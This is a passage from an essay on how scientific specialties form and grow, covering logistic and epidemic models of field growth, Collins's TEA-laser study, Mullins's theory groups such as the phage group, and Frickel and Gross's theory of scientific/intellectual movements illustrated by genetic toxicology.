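Through year 3 the two areas are the same size to the nearest person. Even the gap of five people in year 5 is smaller than the errors in most real counts, which miss some papers and confuse authors who share a name. The ceiling, K, affects growth only through N/K, which in year 3 is 4.3% for one area and 0.43% for the other, and a small change in r hides the difference. Researchers can estimate the ceiling with some confidence only when growth has visibly slowed, by which time the area may be near half its final size. A new discovery or source of money can then raise the ceiling. A few years of rapidly rising paper counts in AI alignment therefore cannot show how large that field will become.

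It can be hard to tell whether a curve is logistic. Warren Hagstrom, reviewing Crane's book in 1973, thought straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of its graphs just as well. G. Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar objected that the growth might be an artefact of counting, since a specialty has no natural boundary and the shape of its curve depends on which papers the analyst includes. Chubin's bibliography of 324 works on specialties from 1972 to 1981 shows roughly straight-line growth with a bump in 1979, although several of the subject's founders knew one another from Price's conference. Crane's theory would not have predicted a straight line, though ten years is a short period.

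### Ideas as epidemics

William Goffman, a mathematician at Western Reserve University, proposed that scientific ideas spread much as infections do. He published a general version of the theory in 1964 with Vaun Newill, a colleague at the medical school, and two years later applied it to research on mast cells, which are involved in allergic reactions. Harmon (2008), in *Remembering William Goffman*, credits him with pioneering this use of epidemiology.

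The simplest epidemic model divides a population of P people into three classes. S is the number who are susceptible, meaning that they might take up the idea, I is the number actively using it, and R is the number who have stopped. Then

dS/dt = −βSI/P

dI/dt = βSI/P − γI

dR/dt = γI.

Here β is the number of people an adopter would persuade each year if everyone they met were susceptible, and γ is the yearly rate at which adopters stop being active. Adopters stay active for 1/γ years on average, so the reproduction number is R0 = β/γ. In the studies of academic jobs, R0 was the number of doctorates a professor supervises. For ideas, it is the number of people one adopter would persuade while active if nearly everyone else were still susceptible. An idea with an R0 below 1 dies out. Someone who persuades one person every two years and stays active for six years has an R0 of 3.

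If nobody ever stops, γ is zero and S equals P − I. The second equation becomes dI/dt = βI(1 − I/P), which is the logistic equation with P as its ceiling. In the epidemic model, K is therefore the number of people who could ever take up the idea, but nobody can count them in advance.

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) applied epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. They identified users of the diagrams by going page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan (1949 to 1954) and the Soviet Union (1952 to 1959). Their models allowed for new people entering physics. The table gives the average estimates of R0.

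| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apprenticeship | 6.8 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| With apprenticeship | 23.2 | 105.4 | 55.9 |
| With apprenticeship and sceptics | 15.0 | 65.2 | 25.1 |

Japan ranked first in every model, which fits what historians know about how closely its physicists were organised after the war. The values are much less reliable than Japan's ranking, since the Soviet value varies ninefold between models. They are high mainly because physicists could go on teaching the diagrams for many years, and six to eight years of data give little evidence of how long that lasts.

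The third model fitted the data about equally well whether the adopters of the diagrams or the sceptics eventually won. Bettencourt and colleagues kept only the solutions in which the adopters won, using knowledge of the outcome that a forecaster in 1954 would not have had.

### Six fields and their estimates

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues extended the work to six fields in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), using database searches to count authors. Two were rival theories about the early universe: inflation (an extremely rapid expansion) and cosmic strings (thin defects that might have formed as the universe cooled). The others were prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The periods in the table are the inverses of the fitted rates.

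| Field | R0 | Apprenticeship (years) | Active period (years) | Output exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.37 |

The last column comes from a separate rule that relates new papers to new authors: papers = C × authors^α, where C is a constant. When the number of new authors in a year doubles, new papers rise about 2.4 times in inflation research but only 1.7 times in prion research. For quantum computing, the exponent α was 1.00 until new authors reached about 1,000 a year. The same field can therefore appear to grow at different rates depending on whether papers or people are counted.

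The model fitted all six fields closely, but it had nine adjustable numbers, four for the starting populations and five for the rates. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also had to assume that the pool of potential recruits began to grow in 1990. With a model this flexible, a good fit is weak evidence that ideas spread by the mechanism in the equations.

Research on inflation is the hardest case for Crane's account. The number of authors rose in nearly a straight line for more than 20 years, which on her account would suggest few personal ties. Yet inflation has the highest estimated contact rate of the six fields in the fitted model. Contact was so effective that the supply of new physicists limited growth, and the estimate of the contact rate hardly affected the result. Because straight-line growth can occur when contact is either rare or plentiful, it cannot be used to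 infer a field's social organisation.

The forecasts had a problem because the ceiling on growth was unknown. The model predicted that quantum computing would begin to level off within five to ten years, and that nanotube research might do so over about a decade. An estimate made in 2007 could not account for the US National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which authorised more than a billion dollars for quantum research.

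A growth curve also does not show why a field slows down. Research on cosmic strings and on prions followed the same familiar S-shape, but the two fields slowed for different reasons. Cosmic strings lost support when measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe favoured inflation, while prion research ran short of money in the late 1990s.

These models assume that every scientist is equally likely to meet every other. *Can Epidemic Models Describe the Spread of Research Topics Across Disciplines?* (Kiss, Broom and Rafols, 2009) relaxed this assumption by running an epidemic model on a network of links between disciplines. This is more realistic, but it still does not specify what passes between two scientists when they meet.

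### What scientists learn only in person

The British sociologist Harry Collins (not Ben-David's co-author Randall Collins) studied this in laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that by the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique.

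None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Middlemen were no help unless they had built a working laser themselves, and scientists twice failed after learning from someone who had all the details but had not built one.

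The scientists who taught others to build the laser often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

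The British groups were slow to co-operate because they were competing. Hosts usually answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer information they had not been asked for. One scientist described his policy as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratories made no new contacts when Collins told them about others working on the same problem.

Collins used the case to criticise Crane's methods. Scientists can report on a questionnaire where they got a piece of information, but they may be unable to describe a skill or remember who gave them an idea. Collins had located the seven laboratories by asking each group to name others, and he also tested how well other methods found them. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country found three, a check of grant applications found four, and a search for papers citing the original work found one. Mapping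 a young field from citations can therefore miss most of its groups, although some of these had probably not yet had time to publish.

Collins's findings support Price and Crane on the importance of personal contact but cast doubt on how they measured it. They also count against a simple epidemic model, since a visit could fail to pass on the skill even when both sides wanted it to. Collins admitted that he had chosen an unusually suitable case, a new experimental technique that nobody had learned as a student. But personal contact also seems to have mattered for Feynman diagrams, which needed only pencil and paper. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of just one case in the three countries where physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from publications alone.

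### Whether contact causes growth

Crane's surveys cannot show that networks made research areas grow, because a promising problem might have attracted many people who then began to talk to one another. Harvey adds that the argument risks becoming circular, because sociologists who assume that rapid growth requires an invisible college will also assume that every fast-growing area has one before they look for it.

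The Soviet physicists provide better evidence of cause and effect. The Cold War cut off their informal contact with American colleagues just months before Feynman diagrams appeared, for reasons unrelated to the diagrams' value. The technique spread slowly among them until longer visits began in 1955, and then its rate of spread caught up with that in the United States and Japan. Lack of contact was probably not the only cause of the slow spread, since the leading theorist Lev Landau had banned discussion of the diagrams from his seminar in the early 1950s. The case also concerns a technique, which people in many specialties can use without forming a new specialty.

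Chubin accepted many of the objections to growth curves but still thought specialties were worth studying. He distinguished work that infers a community from its publications, work that requires evidence of ties between people, and work that examines the science through interviews and observation. He wanted to combine them so that researchers could check a curve against what participants knew about their own field. He also cited Thomas Gieryn, who replied to sociologists who trusted only laboratory observation that their interpretations might contain as many hidden assumptions as citation counts do. This seems a fair answer, since the methods have different weaknesses and agreement between them would be hard to explain as an artefact of any one.

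Chubin did not expect research areas to have boundaries, so he preferred to speak of "research circles", which scientists join and leave throughout their careers, sometimes belonging to two or three at once. This describes scientific life well but makes a circle's members harder to count. He also recalled a remark by the sociologist David Edge that the best work in a specialty may be over by the time anyone studies it. Nicholas Mullins dealt with this delay by reconstructing how particular groups had developed from their earliest contacts.

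## Theory groups and the stages by which a specialty forms

Nicholas Mullins, one of the four researchers at Price's Yale meeting, wanted to know what happens between a few scientists' first conversations and the day universities advertise jobs in their subject. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), he traced this history for the phage group, whose members studied the viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. He later used the term "theory group" for any set of researchers who share a programme and pass through the same four stages, of which the invisible college is only one.

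### From scattered researchers to a specialty

Mullins described the stages by the ties between researchers. Two scientists may discuss their current work, publish together, be teacher and student, or work in the same laboratory. The table follows Harvey's (2012) account in *Social Research Glossary*.

| Stage | Size | Main ties | What moves the group on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two or more researchers with similar interests | Few or none | A promising result that attracts like-minded people |
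| Network | Overlapping pairs and threes | Conversation, some joint papers, the first students | An agreed programme and a place to gather |
| Cluster | At least three researchers with doctorates, plus students, in one or a few institutions | Joint papers, apprenticeship, a shared workplace | Students who succeed and take posts elsewhere |
| Specialty | Too large for one institution | Journals, meetings and regular training | |

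In the normal stage, people give the problem only part of their time, soon move on, and train no students in it. The name is confusing because, as Harvey points out, Kuhn's "normal science" means orderly work within a paradigm, which on Mullins's account arrives only in the last stage. In the network stage, people working on the problem begin to recruit one another, though few of them think of themselves as a group. They change partners often, and without a research breakthrough the process stops at this stage.

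Members of a cluster know they belong to one, and outsiders often have a name for it. The members develop their own culture, and their contacts narrow to people with similar interests, especially among the students. But a cluster still depends on personal ties, so it can collapse if a few people leave. It becomes a specialty when institutions recognise certain jobs as belonging to it and regularly train people for them. Members then lose much of their sense of community, because they know many colleagues only through their papers. Mullins thought most groups never become specialties.

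### Leaders, programmes and places to train

A group needs an intellectual leader, who decides which problems matter and judges the work, and an organising leader, who finds money and posts and brings people together. One person can fill both roles. The group also needs a programme statement, which sets out the problems and acceptable ways of working on them, and a centre where students can learn by working alongside members. Early successes give outsiders a reason to join. Mullins suspected that the programme mattered most, because researchers who simply move from one experiment to the next have little to hold them together.

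Harvey objects that Mullins did not explain where the money and posts come from. Mullins even held that how a group moves from stage to stage can be explained without reference to individual personalities, the wider society or the history of ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the list of what a group needs, since a leader is a particular person and somebody outside the group usually pays for the training centre.

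### Max Delbrück and the phage group

Max Delbrück was a German theoretical physicist who had worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. According to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, he turned to biology hoping that living things would present paradoxes like those that had led to quantum physics. He never found any, and eventually decided that the known laws of physics and chemistry were enough to explain life. In 1935 he contributed a quantum-mechanical model of the gene to a paper on mutation. Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* recounts how Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor who had grown bored with medicine, read the paper a few years later while specialising in radiology and dabbling in physics in Rome.

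Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the late 1930s to work on fruit flies. According to *Deep Reads*, a chance conversation there drew his attention to bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that gave the group its name. They suited a physicist because they were simple, multiplied quickly and were easy to count. Edgar and Wood write in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* (1968) that a phage called T4 completes its first new particle 23 minutes after infecting a cell. By 35 minutes the cell contains more than a hundred particles, and it bursts.

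The group's most important early success came in 1943. Biologists did not know why a few bacteria survive a phage attack. If contact with the virus made some of them resistant, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors. If resistance came from chance mutations before the attack, while the bacteria were multiplying, the numbers should vary greatly, because a mutation ten generations before the attack leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while a mutation in the last generation leaves a single resistant cell. Luria and Delbrück found differences far too large for sampling error. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) record that the idea was Luria's, and that Delbrück supplied a complete mathematical theory of the experiments within two weeks of hearing it.

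Biologists who studied phages hardly formed a group from about 1935 to 1945. Luria and Delbrück worked at different universities, the war isolated other researchers, and there was little regular contact among them. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages so that they could compare their results.

He had also realised that he would not get enough students by ordinary means to keep up the momentum. In 1945, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*, he started a summer phage course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. The laboratory also had seminars and flexible short-term funds, and it became the place where newcomers learned the methods and met the people who used them.

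More than 40% of the phage group were physicists. Histories often credit this to Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* (1944), which presented the gene as a problem for physics. *Biophysics* describes the book's readers as physicists and physical chemists, many of them weary of war work and looking for something new. But the book never mentions phages, and *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (2023) quotes historians who suspect molecular biologists of choosing famous physicists as founders. Schrödinger probably made some physicists curious about genes, but they needed someone like Delbrück to give them a problem they could work on.

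Mullins found that recruitment to the phage group was highest in the network stage, and that most people did not stay long. At any given time, members worked mainly in pairs and threes. Most of the earliest members left, and even the later cluster had no constant core, though it had a recognised name, common beliefs, a shared way of life and frequent contact among its current members. This turnover fits slightly awkwardly with a theory in which a group succeeds as ties among its members grow denser. Much of the group's continuity seems to have come from the course, the standard phages and Delbrück's leadership, which could outlast any particular collaboration.

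Outside money helped too. Creager, in *The paradox of the phage group*, points out that phages are viruses and virus research was well funded by private and public sources. When James Watson lost a fellowship in 1952 because he had decided to leave Copenhagen for Cambridge, Delbrück's strong backing helped him get another from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity. The next year Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

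### How the group dissolved

By the late 1940s Delbrück was back at Caltech, where he could recruit his own students. Jean Weigle, a former professor of physics at Geneva, joined him in 1948. Many later leaders of molecular biology were students or postdoctoral researchers in the Caltech group before taking posts elsewhere.

Delbrück lost interest in phages in the late 1950s and began studying how fungi respond to light. Robert Edgar became the group's leader, and from 1960 the group used a new kind of mutation that disables a gene only under certain conditions. This let them study genes the virus needs to reproduce. William Wood, a biochemist, joined the Caltech faculty in 1964, and he and Edgar studied how a phage assembles itself from its parts. Edgar and Wood reported that by 1968 researchers had identified about 80 of the roughly 150 genes of the phage T4.

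Phage research continued, but as one line of work in a much larger field. Former members of the phage group could take jobs as molecular biologists, and people who had never met Delbrück used phages as a convenient tool. Mullins counted this as success, even though the close-knit group no longer existed.

The phage group was only one source of molecular biology. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* describes two groups behind the field that hardly exchanged information, Delbrück's and the chemists led by Arthur Kornberg. Crystallographers who worked out the shapes of large molecules were a third group. The phage researchers were easier for historians to notice because they celebrated their own history, notably in a 1966 volume for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Harvey complains that people identified the phage group only in retrospect, and that Mullins did not ask how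 its reputation arose. The group's high turnover makes this a serious problem, because its size depends on whether someone who attended for one summer counts as a member.

Some physicists regretted the outcome. Mario Ageno, who turned to biology in Rome in 1959, wanted physics and biology to combine fully. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* reports his complaint that molecular biologists had reduced physics to a source of techniques.

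### Elite and revolutionary groups

In a 1972 article in *Science*, Mullins and Belver Griffith compared the phage group with groups in other fields. They argued that loose networks are enough for ordinary research, but that major changes tend to begin in small groups with strong ties, recognised leaders and deliberate organisation. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) cites their work for this conclusion.

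Griffith and Mullins also distinguished groups by how their discipline received them. A discipline expects important work from an elite group and gives its members jobs and space in the journals, but it resists a revolutionary group, whose members may then have to build their own institutions. The phage group, which had a base at Caltech and support from foundations, was close to the elite type. The followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner are a good example of a revolutionary group. They studied a few animals intensively instead of comparing averages for large groups, had trouble publishing the results, and founded their own journal in 1958. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross later made such resistance central to their theory of intellectual movements.

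A group's own description of its reception may be misleading. In *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, Murray (1994) tested a formal version of the Griffith–Mullins theory on linguistics. One of his main cases was Noam Chomsky, whose followers often described his theory of grammar as a revolution against the linguists who then led the field. But Chomsky's early work grew out of theirs, and Murray found that it had the support of their gatekeepers, above all Bernard Bloch, who edited the journal *Language* from 1941 to 1965. In *Linguistics and Revolution with Particular Reference to the ‘Chomskyan Revolution’*, Koerner accepts this finding, but the linguist Julia Falk replied that Bloch had done no more than any responsible editor would.

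If Murray is right, Chomsky's group had the journal access of an elite group, but its members talked like revolutionaries. Such talk can help even a group that faces little resistance, because it gives students a cause to join. It can also make the group's opponents seem more united than they are.

The growth of linguistics is also hard to interpret. The Linguistic Society of America had 829 members in 1950, 1,768 in 1960 and 4,383 in 1970. Frederick Newmeyer, a supporter of Chomsky's approach, attributed the increase to the appeal of the new theory, but blamed the job market when membership fell after 1971. Koerner reasonably asks why, if enthusiasm for the theory explained the rise, disappointment with it could not explain the fall. Murray attributed part of the growth to the general expansion of higher education. A group that forms while universities are hiring can seem more persuasive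 than it is, because its students get jobs that universities would have filled anyway.

### American sociology as a test

In *Theories and theory groups in contemporary American sociology*, Mullins and Mullins (1973) applied the stages to sociology itself to explain why some theories became established and why all eventually declined. Earlier historians had often traced theories to schools of teachers and pupils. Mullins objected that Talcott Parsons had taught both Robert Bellah, who adopted his approach, and Harold Garfinkel, who founded a rival one, so their shared training could not explain what either went on to think.

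Mullins probably did not do much better. According to Harvey, he treated two theories as similar if the theorists cited similar sources, were colleagues or teacher and student, thought their own work similar, or did work that others thought similar. With so many possible grounds, an analyst can connect almost any set of sociologists in one department.

Harvey considers Mullins's account of the University of Chicago seriously inaccurate. Mullins blamed the decline of its sociology department in the 1930s partly on the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, but did not mention the Depression or the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, one of its leading figures. He also put Everett Hughes in a theory group led by Herbert Blumer, although the evidence suggests that Hughes did not share Blumer's approach. Mullins admitted that the Chicago case needed more research, but the errors matter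 because the stages are supposed to follow from the ties between people, and here he seems to have inferred some of the ties from the stages.

### Radio astronomy and branching

Radio astronomy is harder to fit to the model, because it became a large specialty with little sign of revolt. Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Labs, detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s. In 1937 Grote Reber, a radio enthusiast near Chicago, built a dish in his yard. His results appeared in the *Astrophysical Journal* but drew modest attention, and the American Institute of Physics describes him as the world's only radio astronomer for nearly a decade.

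Many physicists and engineers trained in radar during the Second World War. Some of them continued to work with similar equipment afterward, especially at Cambridge under Martin Ryle and at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, under Bernard Lovell. *Astronomy Transformed* (Edge and Mulkay 1976) is the standard study of these British groups. Edge had been a radio astronomer at Cambridge, which gave him unusually good access to the participants but may also have made him sympathetic to them.

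Edge and Mulkay found that optical astronomers had mostly co-operated with the radio researchers. Almost nobody had a theory of what the sky looked like at radio wavelengths, so the radio researchers did not need to overthrow one. They also worked mainly in physics departments, so they were not competing for astronomers' chairs the way the German psychologists had competed for philosophers' chairs. Work on the Sun and meteors led to the discovery of unexpected radio sources, which raised further research problems. The groups tended to avoid overlap by developing different instruments. Jodrell Bank became known for a giant dish, and Cambridge for linking smaller aerials to act as one large instrument.

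Mulkay called this pattern branching. Scientists come across something unexplored, move into it, and train others to study it without first having to defeat opponents. Radio astronomy formed this way. Researchers at Cambridge and Sydney argued bitterly in the 1950s over how many faint radio sources there were, but that dispute was among radio astronomers themselves.

Part of Mullins's account still holds. Ryle and Lovell were effective leaders, and their laboratories trained students. Physics World's *Radio astronomy from amateur roots to worldwide groups* describes how engineers and astronomers slowly learned to work together until universities could produce ready-trained radio astronomers. The case counts mainly against the idea that a group must begin with a new theoretical outlook, because new instruments and an unexplored sky gave these researchers enough to do without one.

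### Specialties held together by a technique

The sociologist John Law reached a similar conclusion in 1973 from interviews with X-ray crystallographers, who work out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the pattern of spots it produces when X-rays are directed at it. Law distinguished three kinds of specialty by what their members share. Members of a technique-based specialty share instruments and methods, those of a theory-based specialty share a body of theory, and those of a subject-matter specialty share an interest in the same problem or object, on which people with different skills can work together.

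X-ray crystallography was a technique-based specialty, whose members could study salts, metals or wool and still judge whether a colleague had done the work properly. Some of them extended the method to proteins, and in 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) obtained the first clear X-ray pattern from a protein crystal. But nobody worked out a protein's three-dimensional structure until John Kendrew's group did so for myoglobin in the late 1950s.

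Mullins would have expected a group to struggle if it went more than 20 years without its main success. The protein crystallographers probably survived such a wait because other crystallographers understood why the problem was hard and could see partial progress. From 1947 they also had steady support from Britain's Medical Research Council. A shared technique can therefore partly make up for a lack of the early successes that Mullins emphasized, provided somebody funds the group in the meantime.

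Researchers can now look for Mullins's stages in publication records. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) examined co-authorship in 50 topics. In 22 of them, separate groups of authors first linked up in a loose, tree-like network and then became densely connected, which fits Mullins's step from network to cluster fairly well. Randomly chosen papers did not show this pattern, so a larger number of papers alone does not explain it. The other 28 topics did not go through the full sequence, but co-authorship does not capture conversation or teaching, and some of these topics may never have been communities.

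### Groups that failed

Mullins began with a group that had become famous, which makes it hard to tell what caused its success. Suppose 100 groups form and 20 of them become specialties. A study of the successes finds that 18 of the 20, or 90%, had an energetic organiser. If 72 of the 80 failures, also 90%, had one too, then having an organiser made no difference, but a study of only the successes could not show this.

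Murray dealt with the problem by including theorists around whom no group formed, as well as groups that came to dominate a discipline. According to Murray, coherent groups have good ideas, an intellectual leader and an organising leader. Murray's choice of cases still leaves out theorists unknown to historians, but it at least makes it possible to disprove the theory.

In their 1973 book on sociology, Mullins and Mullins described a failure, small-group theory, which they called "the light that failed". In the 1940s and 1950s its researchers watched people work together in laboratories and recorded who spoke, who agreed and who took charge. They had respected leaders, including Robert Bales at Harvard and the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who founded a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1945. Lewin died two years later, and his centre moved to Michigan. Small-group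 research continued, but sociologists never organised a lasting specialty around a single theory of groups. The small-group researchers had most of what Mullins said a group needs, so those conditions at best help a specialty form.

Charles Fisher's *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) describes a more complete collapse. Invariant theory was a major branch of nineteenth-century algebra, concerned with quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change. In ax² + 2bxy + cy², for instance, ac − b² keeps its value when the axes rotate. Fisher gave more weight to a shortage of successors than to the usual explanation, that David Hilbert ended the subject around 1890 by solving its central problem. He pointed out that mathematicians went on publishing about invariants afterwards. The subject's British leaders had few research students. James Joseph Sylvester trained some in the United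 States, but many of them went to colleges that expected little research. In Germany, Paul Gordan's best-known student, Emmy Noether, wrote her dissertation on invariants and then left for abstract algebra. Hilbert's solution must have made the subject less attractive to students, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Invariant theory revived in the 1960s, when mathematicians trained in algebraic geometry found a new use for it.

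## New fields as scientific and intellectual movements

Mullins described how the members of a group come to know one another, but said less about how they deal with colleagues who oppose their work. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) addressed that problem with ideas from research on political protest. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as an organised collective effort to establish a research programme or other intellectual project against resistance from others in the field.

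The same people can be both a theory group and a movement, as Skinner's followers were. People form a theory group if they have ties to one another and a shared programme, and a movement if they also organise against resistance. The phage group was too well supported to be much of a movement, and the British radio astronomers met too little opposition to count as one. A movement's members may also come from several groups, or want only to introduce a new method or redraw the boundaries of a field.

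According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, Frickel and Gross saw several differences between scientific and intellectual movements and political ones. For example, scientists mainly risk their reputations, and they pursue contentious aims by mundane means, usually conferences, journals and grant applications.

Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions about when movements emerge and succeed. A year earlier, Frickel's *Chemical Consequences* (2004) had traced the origins of genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other outside agents damage genes. Because the book came before the theory, the case can illustrate the propositions but is not an independent test of them.

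### Complaints from eminent scientists

Frickel and Gross's first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scientists are unhappy with the main direction of their field. Breaking with colleagues is risky, and Frickel and Gross doubted that ambition alone would lead people to do it. A grievance gives scientists a reason to take the risk, and those with high status have the secure posts and good contacts that allow them to act.

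Eminent scientists voiced the complaints behind genetic toxicology early. Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in 1941 that mustard gas causes mutations, and over the next two decades geneticists came to use such chemicals as laboratory tools. A few, including the Nobel laureates Hermann Muller and Joshua Lederberg, worried about chemicals in food, drugs and pesticides. At a conference in Princeton in 1960, the microbiologist Sol Goodgal complained that speakers had said too much based on too few facts. Lederberg replied that nothing would happen unless scientists became at least a little excited. Muller put the case to the US Food and Drug Administration in 1962, with little effect. Alexander Hollaender, who directed the Biology Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, also failed to interest universities, chemical companies and scientific societies.

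These complaints went on for most of a decade before a movement formed, so they cannot explain why it formed when it did. The proposition is only that complaints make a movement more likely. Eminent scientists often complain about their fields, so testing the proposition would require knowing how many of those complaints were not followed by a movement.

Some movements also began with people who had little academic standing. Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)* gives gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies as examples of fields that grew out of such movements. Frickel and Gross partly allowed for this, noting that women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that its accepted ideas did not fit their experience. But their observation explains where a grievance came from without requiring anyone of high status to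 share it.

### Money and posts

The second proposition is that movements do better when they have access to resources such as jobs, research money, prestige and places to publish. A shortage of jobs breeds dissent, which helps a movement recruit, but its members eventually need secure jobs themselves.

The resources available for genetic toxicology changed in the late 1960s. Essentially all research at Oak Ridge, an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory, was nuclear in 1961. By 1969, 14% was non-nuclear, mostly on environmental and health questions. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave radiation biologists a reason to look for new funding. The government founded the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in 1969, and an Oak Ridge geneticist later led its research on mutations.

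According to Frickel, the central facts about chemical mutation were much the same in 1968 as in 1960. Since the ideas and the people with complaints were already there, the new resources probably explain much of the timing.

But resources can also result from a movement's success. Samuel Epstein, a member of the new Environmental Mutagen Society, helped draft the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1970, and he and two other members testified at Senate hearings in 1971. Congress passed the act in 1976, adding mutation tests to the requirements for new chemicals and so creating a market for the field's work. Because successful movements will have plenty of resources after they succeed, a fair test of whether resources lead to success would count only those available beforehand.

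### Places to meet recruits

Frickel and Gross's third proposition is about what they call micromobilization contexts, places such as laboratories, departments and conferences where members of a movement spend time with possible recruits. This gives members time to teach their methods and persuade people that the work has a future.

In September 1968, forty biologists met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and decided to form the Environmental Mutagen Society. It had 87 members in June 1969, 276 by December and 452 by the following summer. The society helped run workshops that taught testing methods to scientists from the drug industry and government. Frickel counted the conferences, training courses, new societies and similar events that helped build the field, and found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, then 12 in 1969, and an average of 13 a year through 1976.

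The number of publications rose as well. The subject index for an average volume of *Mutation Research* had 17.5 entries on chemical mutagens in 1968 and 120.3 in 1972. Entries on radiation rose only from 22.5 to 28.

As with Crane's invisible colleges, it is hard to tell whether contact caused the growth or resulted from it. Frickel dates the surge in publications to 1968, before the society existed, and some of the research behind those papers must have begun even earlier. The meetings probably did not start the growth, though they may have sustained it and given it direction.

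### Chemicals as a genetic hazard

The fourth proposition is that a movement's success depends on framing, or presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people in the field. Scholars want their work to match the kind of scholar they think they are, so a movement's members may need to describe the same programme differently to each audience.

The geneticist James Crow wrote a report on chemical mutagens after a panel of the National Institutes of Health discussed them in 1966. The agency's director twice declined to publish it. In 1968 it appeared in the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* as "Chemical Risk to Future Generations", and other activists soon borrowed its arguments and wording. The article contained little that was new to mutation researchers, but it presented chemicals as a danger to the whole population, possibly as serious as radiation.

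The activists also changed the name of their subject to suit their listeners. They often called it "genetic toxicology" when speaking to pharmacologists, "environmental mutagenesis" with federal administrators, and "mutation research" among themselves. By the 1980s the main justification for the field had also changed, from protecting future generations to understanding cancer.

Nobody can be sure a frame fits until people have responded to it, which is a problem for this proposition. Peter Alexander, a chemist who had become a radiation biologist, had already compared chemicals with radiation in 1960 and complained that scientists neglected the chemicals, but his articles started no movement. If much the same message failed in 1960 and succeeded in 1968, the audience's circumstances had probably changed more than the framing.

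Genetic toxicology may also have met too little resistance to count as a movement. Its leaders included journal editors and laboratory directors, and most of the opposition Frickel describes was indifference. He argues that the leaders were still challenging their discipline, because they asked geneticists to share the problem of mutation with other fields and to do applied work just as biology was gaining respect as an experimental science. This is reasonable, but it makes the definition so broad that almost anyone who founds an interdisciplinary field is leading a movement.

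The philosopher Daniel Little raises a more general problem in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*. He thinks Frickel and Gross identified conditions that help movements but did not offer a general theory, and he wanted more detail on how particular institutions and networks produce the result. The genetic toxicology case supports him, because all four conditions were present by 1970 and the propositions give no measure of how much each contributed.

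### Eminent founders and blocked careers

Role hybridization seems to predict a different kind of founder, someone who, like Wundt, is blocked from getting a professorship. The leaders of genetic toxicology were not blocked in this way. Frickel found that 70% of the 24 officers and councillors of the Environmental Mutagen Society in August 1970 were between 40 and 55 years old. All the academics among them had tenure, and all but one were full professors.

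The two theories are easier to reconcile if they describe different people. Eminent scientists can risk launching a field because they have the reputation to persuade funders and little to lose if the attempt fails. But many will keep their old posts and interests. The people who fill the new field's jobs are more likely to be junior researchers with poor prospects elsewhere. If so, Frickel and Gross's first proposition applies mainly to the launch of a field, while the job-market part of role hybridization applies mainly to recruitment.

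This does not work for Wundt, who was both the blocked candidate and the founder. However, Ben-David and Collins compared the standing of two disciplines, whereas Frickel and Gross considered the standing of individuals. A physiologist without a chair could still bring the prestige of physiology to philosophy. Conversely, the Oak Ridge biologists were eminent and had secure careers, but their field was losing funding and their research programmes were insecure.

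According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross expected younger scholars to lead movements that stay within the intellectual world, and older scholars to lead those with ties to political movements, because older scholars can better survive the damage to their careers. Genetic toxicology, with its links to environmentalism, fits this expectation well.

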